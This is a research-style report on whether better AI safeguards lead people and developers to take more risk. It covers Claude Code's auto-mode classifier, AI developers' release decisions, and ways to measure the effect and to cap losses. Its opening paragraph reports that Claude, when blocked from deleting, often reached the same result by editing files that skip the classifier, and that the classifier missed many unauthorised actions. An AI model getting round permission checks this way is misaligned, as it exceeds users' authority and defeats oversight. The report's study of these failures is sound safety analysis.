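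Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. One reason was that 37% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, Claude often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorized actions that did reach it, and wrongly blocked 32% of permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because their own tasks were designed to be ambiguous.

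*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents on the same tasks in November. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The equivalent checks in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions. The 54% isn't clear evidence that Claude Code had improved since April, because with only 24 actions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

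Most of these failures began with an incomplete request. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three agents, 132 broke a rule that nobody had given to the agent or the classifier. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old test files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell to 8%. When they reran the tasks from the start with the rules included, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

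The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will leave things out. Still, the result suggests that someone who relies on the guardrail and writes vaguer instructions could lose much of its benefit.

### How much more risk would cancel the gain?

In the August experiment, the testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11.0%. If the average loss from each command stays the same, the classifier's benefit disappears when the agent attempts

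86.4 ÷ 11.0 ≈ 7.8

times as many dangerous commands as before. The table starts with 1,000 dangerous attempts, of which the testers would let through 864.

| Dangerous attempts with the classifier | Number it lets through | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 0% |
| 1,250 | 138 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 220 | 15% |
| 4,000 | 441 | 44% |
| 7,845 | 864 | 100% |
| 9,000 | 991 | 117% |

A rise of 7.8 times would be very large. If the average loss also doubled because people let Claude work on more important systems, the break-even point would fall to 3.9 times.

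It also depends on whom the classifier replaces and what kind of work the agent does:

| What the classifier replaces | Share missed before | Share the classifier misses | Break-even rise in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks at all | 100% | 11.0% | 9.1 times |
| The August testers | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.8 times |
| The same testers, using the March miss rate | 86.4% | 17% | 5.1 times |
| A careful reviewer who misses 40% | 40% | 11.0% | 3.6 times |
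| The same testers, on vague requests | 86.4% | 54% | 1.6 times |

The last three rows are only illustrations, because the careful reviewer is invented and nobody has measured how many of the March cases or the AmPermBench actions the testers would have caught. But the rows show that the figure of 7.8 applies to inattentive reviewers and obvious dangers. For a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous commands, switching to auto mode would increase harm slightly even if the agent's work stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

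The number of dangerous attempts can also rise quickly even if the number of tasks stays the same. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code attempted something unauthorised in none of the 32 requests that named an exact target, 2 of the 32 that referred to a single work ticket, and 12 of the 32 that referred to a range of tickets. A programmer who moved from single tickets to ranges would therefore see about six times as many requests lead to unauthorised attempts. The test tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

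### What longer runs and more output leave out

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Although nine is more than 7.8, this doesn't show that users have cancelled the benefit, because the two numbers measure different things. Suppose a task takes 90 commands and Claude used to stop for approval after every ten. In auto mode it runs all 90 without stopping. The time between interruptions has risen ninefold, but Claude has run the same commands and made the same number of dangerous attempts.

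Some of the increase may reflect bigger tasks, but the figure can't show how much.

According to Anthropic, people who use auto mode on its plans for teams and large companies ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. If each pull request carried the same risk as before, dangerous attempts would also rise by 25%, which would offset only about 4% of the safety benefit. But the number of pull requests is a poor measure of risk. One that fixes a spelling mistake counts the same as one that changes how a company stores payments, and Claude can delete a live database without creating a pull request. Teams that adopted auto mode may also have been more productive to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

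To measure the real rise, researchers would need to count dangerous attempts per user, including those the classifier blocks. Gusto has some of this data. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, but some of those blocks will have been mistakes, and there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

The customer accounts Vorwerck collected do show people giving Claude new work. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Zhou said only auto mode makes this kind of work possible. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health said employees no longer have to watch their agents for hours.

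Nuro's overnight work increases exposure, but it may not be an offset as defined in the first section. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours on large tasks, so longer runs are an intended use. Zhou's agent also left its changes for someone to review in the morning. Both Zhou and Magnussen still require approval for some actions that affect other people, such as sending messages. Anthropic chose these customers for its website, where companies with a bad experience would be unlikely to appear.

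Giving up plan approval may matter more than letting agents run longer. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026), the programmer Jeroen Vonk recalls moving all his work to auto mode in June and giving up Plan mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they do seem to read them. Anyone who gives up both kinds of approval loses the one they were paying attention to, and the experiment with the testers didn't measure that loss. Vonk's is only one person's account, and Anthropic hasn't said how many other users have made the same switch.

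Vonk also points out that he chose auto mode knowing what it did, while a default applies to people who never thought about it. Those people may not change their behaviour much at first, because they may not have noticed the guardrail. But they may still become complacent, because they no longer see what Claude is doing.

### Drawing people back from no checks at all

A better guardrail can also reduce risk by more than its designers expected, if it leads people to stop avoiding checks. Claude Code has a bypass mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode before auto mode became the default. It also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

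Others had weakened the checks without switching them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing certain commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to let Claude run almost anything. For example, a rule that allows any Python program also allows one that deletes files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so it restores a check that many people had removed, perhaps without realising.

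Suppose there are 1,000 sessions with one dangerous attempt in each. In 250, the user bypasses all checks, and in the other 750, the user approves actions as carelessly as the testers did. About 898 dangerous commands get through. If auto mode replaces manual approval in the 750 sessions and the other users still bypass all checks, the number falls to about 333. If half of those users then switch to auto mode because it is convenient enough, the number falls to about 221, which is an offset of about −20%.

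Gusto says it adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass checks completely. Kunsman wanted the speed of bypass mode with some protection, and judged auto mode the better choice. Nuro, by contrast, had considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow. The same guardrail can therefore reduce exposure at one company and increase it at another. Anthropic has not published the share of sessions that bypassed checks after August, a figure that would help show which effect was larger.

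The people who bypass checks may also be the hardest to persuade to switch to auto mode. Some run Claude inside an isolated container, where it can't do much damage, and Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for that kind of use. Moving these users to auto mode would prevent less damage than the example suggests.

### How developers of agent products rank risks

The Claude Code figures describe people using a finished agent, but developers also decide how much protection is enough. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. They then chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and described its causes and consequences and the controls they used.

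When ranking risks, 14 of the 35 considered how robust their models, tools and other components were. They tended to give lower priority to risks linked to components they trusted. One developer worried less about agents inventing tool calls because the team had adopted a better method and larger models rarely made this mistake.

The developers put less effort into a risk once they felt protected from it. This could be the start of risk compensation, but it is closer to the crowding out described earlier. It may also have been the right decision, if they used the time to address a more dangerous risk. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether these teams later gave their agents harder tasks or wider permissions.

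The developers gave several reasons for doing so. Twelve said that controls made their agents less useful, for instance by limiting which tools the agents could use. Ten said safety work competed with business priorities, and nine said they had put it off because of time pressure. Controls that protect people without making the product worse, as auto mode is meant to, would reduce this conflict. They would also remove one reason a team might keep an agent's permissions narrow.

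Many of the developers didn't trust their guardrails enough to be less cautious. Seventeen worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also relied on AI and could fail in the same unpredictable ways as the agent. Some gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to prevent it. If guardrails become more reliable, developers may have less reason to be cautious.

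Fifteen developers also felt limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or seemed outside their job. One said that making the agent reproducible was a technical task, but that any remaining failures were the organisation's responsibility. Such a team might add a risky feature because it assumes another team's guardrail will catch the mistakes, even though the other team designed that guardrail for the agent's earlier, simpler work.

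The interviews come from one company and rely on what developers said about their own decisions. Everyone interviewed had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, so they were probably more cautious than most developers.

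## Do AI developers use safety gains to release sooner or more?

Some AI developers hold a model back until its safeguards improve, so a better safeguard can lead directly to a release. Public evidence doesn't show whether they also release more, or sooner, than the safeguard justifies. In economic models of AI companies and rival states, better safety can raise or lower total risk, depending mainly on how cautious they were beforehand.

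### Rivals, investors and other people's losses

A developer also has to consider what its rivals will do, while the shop manager in the earlier examples only had to compare an agent's savings with its mistakes. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. It says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A developer that keeps a safety gain as extra margin may lose customers to one that uses it to release earlier.

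Investors may add to this pressure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described AI companies as racing for market share and investors' money, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. The sale raised $81 billion in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

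But investors don't always punish caution. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, and the share price rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's price is weak evidence, especially because rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread that weekend.

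Much of the harm also falls on people other than the developer. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, while the developer keeps the revenue from its other customers. Such a developer, like the operator who bore only a quarter of each loss, may already be taking so much risk that a new safeguard hardly changes its behaviour.

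### A safety rule that lets the developer do less

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical assistant. The developer first makes the system safe to some level d. The specialist then raises the safety to a final level s, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety. If they share it equally and have the same costs, then

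developer's profit = s/2 − d²

specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − d)²

With no rule, the developer and the specialist each do best by adding 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each earns about 0.19. If a regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.4, which is below the current level, the developer can stop doing safety work, because the specialist will still bring the product up to 0.4 in order to sell it. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

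| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule for the specialist can backfire only if it is weaker than what the two companies would have done anyway. Rules for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off. The companies can't achieve this with a simple promise, because the specialist acts last and would gain by doing less than it agreed to. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule backfires and some pair of stronger rules helps everyone whenever each company gets a share of the revenue.

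These results depend on buyers paying more for safety. If buyers can't tell how safe an AI agent is, the developer has little reason to work on safety voluntarily, so a weak rule would displace little of that work. The model also assumes the regulator enforces the rule strictly.

The developer here does less safety work because somebody else must do more, an effect called crowding out. Something similar could happen if a government required every shop to put dynamic limits on its agents but required nothing of the companies that build those agents.

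### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology, and suggests that similar pressures affect technology companies. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version raises the state's chance of winning, but also the risk of a disaster for both sides. A state that keeps learning for long enough can use the technology without risk, but its rival may win first.

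How much risk the rivals accept depends partly on how bad it is to lose. In one of the examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. Solving the model for two evenly matched rivals, with the settings from its published examples, gives these results:

| How bad losing is, compared with a disaster | Risk each time a state uses the powerful version | Version both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
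|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | Weaker | 9% |
| 30% | 16% | Powerful | 17% |
| 30% | 8% | Powerful | 8% |
| 60% | 22% | Powerful | 23% |
| 60% | 16% | Powerful | 17% |

In the first row, the powerful version is dangerous enough that both states avoid it. When researchers cut its risk from 22% to 16%, both start using it, and the chance of disaster nearly doubles. No direct safety benefit offsets this increase, because neither state was using the powerful version before. Researchers would have to cut its risk to about 8% before the race became safer than it was at first.

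When losing is 60% as bad as a disaster, the same cut from 22% to 16% lowers the overall risk, because both states were already using the powerful version and could not become less cautious. Trammell's model of a single developer has the same pattern.

A state slightly behind can also be more reckless than one that has caught up, if losing would be very harmful and its weaker technology still has a fair chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a related model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

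Unlike these states, several AI companies can share a market, so a delay of a few weeks may lose a company some customers but not the whole contest. Behaviour in the model also changes suddenly between 22% and 16% because it includes only a few versions of the technology. A real company could respond more gradually, for example by releasing a new AI system to a small group of customers first.

### Safeguards as a condition for release

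Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. If tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company might release it only with strong enough filters. Better filters therefore allow the company to release a more capable model. This widening of limits is intended, as it is when an agent earns more freedom, but the evidence comes largely from tests before release, and the company often judges that evidence itself.

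Amodei wants governments to adopt a similar condition, blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, because it rewards them for building safer technology. However, the reward is permission to train or release a more capable model, so the rule would encourage companies to use safety gains for that purpose.

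Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather limit computing power. If such a limit stayed fixed, a company couldn't get more computing power for research by improving its safeguards, but it would also have less to gain from improving them.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have bound it even if its rivals carried on. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an argument against stopping alone. Suppose a company believes that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. By stopping, it would double the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%.

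This argument depends on the company judging its own safety correctly, and a company that benefits from continuing has a reason to overrate it. The argument also assumes that rivals won't follow the company's example, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they often do. He says other companies become interested in Anthropic's responsible practices when they lose job candidates because of them. He adds that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. By attracting job candidates, a good reputation for safety can help a company make its models more capable.

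### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, announced several delays and restrictions:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment.
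- It paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the filters that detect misuse.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

Some news reports confused the six weeks, which apply to training a future model, with the pause on general release, which depends on the filters. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

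Amodei called a six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

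Both could be right. Anthropic continues its other research while pretraining waits, so the company could lose an important part of its lead without dangerous AI arriving much later. The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could be worth far more than three days if it prevented the theft of the model's weights.

The 14-day wait might have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a delay of 37 days before superintelligence. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

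Some critics think these steps are far too small. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the 14 days amount to Amodei offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

Less than two weeks before the essay, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The coalition objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February withdrawal. The November delays partly address the complaint that Anthropic won't slow down, but they don't restore the commitment, because the company chose them and can choose differently next time.

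### Would the release have happened anyway?

Suppose Anthropic improves its misuse filters and then releases the models it has been holding back. Whether the filters reduce harm depends on what the company would have done without them. If it would have released the models anyway, the filters prevent some of the misuse. If it would have kept holding the models back, the filters made the release possible, and any misuse they fail to stop is new harm.

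Most cases are probably somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that the company would have released the model without the safeguard, and r the share of harm that the safeguard prevents. If the company is certain to release the model once the safeguard is ready, the safeguard lowers expected harm when

p > 1 − r

Releasing a model with a filter that prevents 80% of the harm lowers expected harm if the model would otherwise have had more than a 20% chance of being released without the filter. If the filter prevents only 30%, that chance would have to be above 70%. The release may also have large benefits, so harm isn't the only consideration.

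By this test, withdrawing a commitment to pause makes later safeguards look better. If a company would never release a model without good filters, its p is zero, and any misuse after the release is new harm. If it drops that commitment and p rises to 50%, the same 80% filter appears to cut expected harm from 50% to 20% of what an unprotected release would cause. This apparent reduction arises only because the company has become more willing to release without the filter.

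Anthropic's decisions differ in how much they reveal about p:

| Decision | What might have happened without the safeguard | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing general release | Anthropic might have kept the models back, as it says it is doing | How long it would wait if a rival released a similar model |
| Delaying pretraining | Training might have started in November | Whether Anthropic had planned to start then |
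| Making auto mode the default in August | Users might have kept approving actions by hand | Whether Anthropic would have made the change after worse test results |

The pretraining delay shows why it is hard to know what a developer would have done otherwise. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay may not have set the company back. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. That makes deception less likely, but the original schedule is still unknown.

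A company can also delay a release because it has no choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. A forced delay is weak evidence of how the company would use its next safety gain.

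There is even less evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Karpf noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but supporting a general slowdown is different from holding back a model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote, without giving a source, that safety problems had also slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. There appears to be no detailed public account of Google DeepMind holding back a model until a safeguard was ready, or releasing one sooner because of it.

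### Why release dates can't settle it

The dates of a safety improvement and a model release don't show whether one led to the other. Suppose a company finishes a new filter on Monday and releases a model on Wednesday. The model may have been ready for months and waiting for the filter, or the company may have chosen the release date first and told the filter team to finish in time. A rival's launch could also have made the company hurry both.

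A long gap doesn't rule out compensation either. A company that expects good filters next year may start training a more dangerous model now, which means making the most important decision before the filters are ready.

Outsiders would learn more from the plans the company made before it had the safeguard, including its target release date and the test results it would have accepted. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If Anthropic also lets them see its release plans, they may be better able to find out whether it uses safety gains to release sooner or more.

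The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) reports that, of 30 leading AI agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no data from third-party tests. The figures run to the end of 2025, so some developers may have published more since.

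## How can the offset be measured, and which limits resist it?

Researchers could measure the offset by randomly assigning teams a dynamic or fixed limit, then recording the work they give their agents and the harm that follows. Until someone does this, the safest limits are those that still work if operators take more risk. A cap on the total possible loss comes closest to this, but it can also block a lot of useful work.

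### A study with three groups

Suppose researchers recruit teams that already use AI agents and randomly assign each team to one of three groups. In the first, the agent's permissions stay the same. In the second, permissions widen and narrow with the agent's record, and a dashboard shows the team the current permission level. In the third, permissions follow the same rule, but there is no dashboard. The researchers should assign whole teams instead of individuals, because colleagues share agents and would tell each other what they had seen.

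| Comparison | What it isolates | What could confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dynamic limit and fixed limit | The effect of the changing permissions themselves | Teams may notice the changes anyway |
| Visible and hidden dynamic limits | How people respond to seeing the limit | Some teams may take more risk while others protect their agent's record |
| Visible dynamic limit and fixed limit | The overall effect of adopting a dynamic limit | It doesn't show why harm changed |

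If losses average $1,000 a month per team with a fixed limit, $600 with a hidden dynamic limit and $800 with a visible one, the offset is (800 − 600) ÷ (1,000 − 600), or 50%. This assumes that teams with the hidden limit behaved as they would have with a fixed one. Researchers can check this by comparing the tasks the two groups assign. If the hidden group also assigned riskier tasks, its teams had probably noticed the wider permissions.

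Teams could easily notice when an agent stops asking for approval. One solution is to send every group's approval requests to reviewers outside the team. The designers should also write down in advance how much extra work they expect after a promotion.

The analysis should compare all teams in their originally assigned groups, not only those whose agents earned a promotion. A team that can see the threshold may choose easy tasks to reach it, so its agent's record would be weaker evidence than the same record in the hidden group.

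The closest existing experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), compared three ways of giving an agent permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another only those an AI model had flagged, and the third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

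The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the other group. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this. Some participants joined after Yan had begun assigning everyone to the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random. The assistant followed a fixed script, so participants couldn't give it riskier work.

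### What to record

Researchers would need at least six measurements:

- **Task difficulty**, which experts grade on a random sample without knowing which group each task came from.
- **Credentials granted**, meaning the accounts and databases that the agent can reach.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as sending an email to a customer.
- **Run length**, or how long the agent works before it stops.
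- **Human review**, including how much work people check and how many mistakes they catch.
- **Total harm**, including losses to customers and other outsiders.

Recording both the work and the human review would help distinguish added exposure from complacency. Run length alone is weak evidence, as it was with auto mode.

Some of these measures already exist. Anthropic used Claude to score nearly a million agent actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and estimated that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. In separate research on Claude Code, Anthropic estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings, and found that the typical task's value rose by about 25% in seven months. Without the fixed-limit group, researchers could mistake a trend like this for a response to a promotion.

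Other measures would take more work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so many teams would have to start keeping records. Experts may also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Several people should therefore grade each action.

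The main outcome measured should be total harm, because harm per action can fall while total harm rises. If a guardrail cuts the average loss per action by 40% and the team doubles the number of actions, the total loss rises by 20%. A team can also lower its average loss per action without preventing any harm, by having the agent run thousands of harmless lookups.

### How many sessions would it take?

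Serious harm is rare, so the study would have to be very large. Suppose 0.1% of sessions cause harm in one group and 0.2% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

sessions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The answer is about 23,500 per group, or 70,500 for all three. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 24 harmful sessions in one group and 47 in the other. A rise from 0.1% to 0.12% would take about 430,000 sessions per group to detect.

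These figures hold only if sessions are independent, but sessions from the same team resemble each other. If each team contributes 200 sessions and the correlation between sessions from the same team is only 0.01, the researchers need about three times as many, or 70,000 sessions from 350 teams in each group. The correlation could be much higher for some measures. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with 2% for differences between activities. Recruiting more teams would therefore help more than recording extra sessions from the same ones.

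The study could be much smaller if it measured a more common outcome. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once, after an AI model blocks something the agent tried to do. Detecting a doubling from 7% to 14% takes only about 300 independent chats per group. But many blocked actions would have been harmless, and the researchers would have to use the same version of the blocking model throughout.

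They could also sample tasks from each group and run each one many times on copies of the company's systems to see how often it goes wrong, without waiting for real accidents. The best plan is probably to use blocked actions and repeated test runs to detect added exposure, and real losses to check whether that exposure matters.

### Caps on total possible loss

A cap limits how much an agent could lose in a day, whatever its record. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 refunds a day of $100 each and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which costs $500 a day. A new guardrail cuts the error rate to 0.1%, and the shop responds by letting the agent make refunds of $1,000 each.

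| What the agent does | Expected daily loss | Offset fraction | Most it could lose in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 refunds of $100, with 0.5% errors | $500 | Starting point | $100,000 |
| The same refunds, with 0.1% errors | $100 | 0% | $100,000 |
| 1,000 refunds of $1,000, with 0.1% errors | $1,000 | 225% | $1,000,000 |
| 100 refunds of $1,000 and 900 of $100, with 0.1% errors | $190 | 22.5% | $190,000 |

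Without a cap, the agent makes a fifth as many mistakes but loses twice as much money. If only 100 refunds a day can be as large as $1,000 and the rest stay at $100, the expected loss is $190. The last column doesn't depend on the error rate, so it still holds if the agent's record was misleading or an attacker takes control. A value-at-risk limit lacks this protection because it lets a bank hold more when recent prices have been calm.

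The cap can cost more than it saves. If the agent saves $10 of staff time on each large refund and $3 on each small one, handling 900 small refunds instead of large ones costs the shop $6,300 a day, to avoid an expected loss of $810. On average, the cap pays for itself only if the agent gets more than about 0.7% of large refunds wrong. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 420 large refunds without a mistake to rule out an error rate that high. At 100 a day, that would take five days, although customers may take weeks to complain. The shop therefore has a good case for starting with a tight cap and loosening it later, as long as the looser cap still limits the loss to something the shop can afford.

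People could get around a cap by splitting a large refund into small ones or sharing the work among several agents, so the shop has to count all its agents together. In AGENTCAP's sample banking policy, each authorization to send money covers a single payment, but the shop would still need a limit on the day's total. A cap in dollars also wouldn't stop an agent from sending private messages to the wrong person.

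### Records that match the work

If an agent has to earn each type of permission separately, an operator can't use balance lookups to qualify it to send money. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes such a system. An agent moves up a level in one skill only if people correct its work less often than before, the correction rate is low enough, and a person authorizes the move. The software automatically moves it down if its work gets worse.

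People don't seem to make these distinctions consistently by themselves, since the type of activity explained so little of the autonomy that developers reported to Wu and colleagues. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, Yoon (2026) suggests basing the answer on how easily someone can check the work and undo a mistake, however good the model is. This gives operators a reason to keep a tight limit on account closures even after thousands of good refunds.

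An agent takes longer to earn permissions when each type of work requires its own. If it needs 500 good results in each of 20 types, it needs 10,000 in total, and it may never do enough of the rarer types to qualify for them. Broader categories require fewer results but leave operators more room to give the agent harder tasks within a category.

Weighting the evidence by difficulty helps with this. *OSGuard* (2026) added hazards to computer tasks that an agent could normally complete, then tested the agent on them. In 37.8% of runs, the agent finished the task but broke at least one safety rule. A record from the ordinary tasks would not have shown these violations. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that people may wrongly infer that an agent is safe from a long period of good behaviour, because some failures appear only under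 unusual conditions.

The weights should match the work that the operator plans to assign. Suppose an agent has handled 490 simple refunds and 10 disputed ones without a mistake. The upper bounds on its failure rates are about 0.6% for simple refunds and 26% for disputed ones. If half of its future refunds will be disputed, the combined bound is about 13%, far above a 0.5% limit. Pooling all 500 refunds would have given about 0.6%.

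An operator who wants wider permissions has a reason to label easy tasks as hard, so someone else should decide which tasks are difficult.

### Slow widening and fast narrowing

Widening limits slowly gives people time to find problems before the agent takes on more work, and narrowing them quickly reduces the damage when its record worsens. Shihab and colleagues tested a rule that raises an agent by one level only after three good readings in a row, and lowers it immediately if its score falls by more than 0.10 in one step. When the simulated agents suddenly got worse, this rule responded at once, while a rule that also needed three readings to lower the level took two steps longer.

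When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule did much worse. Agents had more authority than their scores justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the test period, compared with about 10 under the slower rule. The fast rule responded only to the size of each drop, so an agent could lose most of its score in small drops without triggering it. A better rule would also lower the agent's level whenever its score was too low for that level, however slowly the score fell.

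False alarms are the main drawback, because each one stops useful work. Widening the limits slowly also doesn't reduce the risk that operators eventually take. An operator who has waited six months for wider permissions may use all of them on the first day. The ETOPS rules for two-engine planes deal with this by requiring a larger safety margin at each step, as well as a longer record.

Narrowing an agent's limits quickly works only if its failures count towards its record. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, worry that if software can easily undo an agent's mistakes, developers may loosen the checks that prevent them. They compare this to risk compensation but note that nobody has measured it in working systems. They propose that every reversal should permanently count against the agent, just as airlines record near misses. Operators may then avoid undoing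 mistakes to protect the agent's record, so a mistake that someone reports and reverses quickly should count for less than one that a customer finds.

### Grants that expire

Permissions that expire after seconds solve a different problem from those that expire after months. In AGENTCAP's sample policy, an authorization to send money lasts 30 seconds. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a system that recalculates each permission at every step. Both approaches stop an agent from using an old permission after conditions change, but neither makes the operator reconsider how much work to give the agent.

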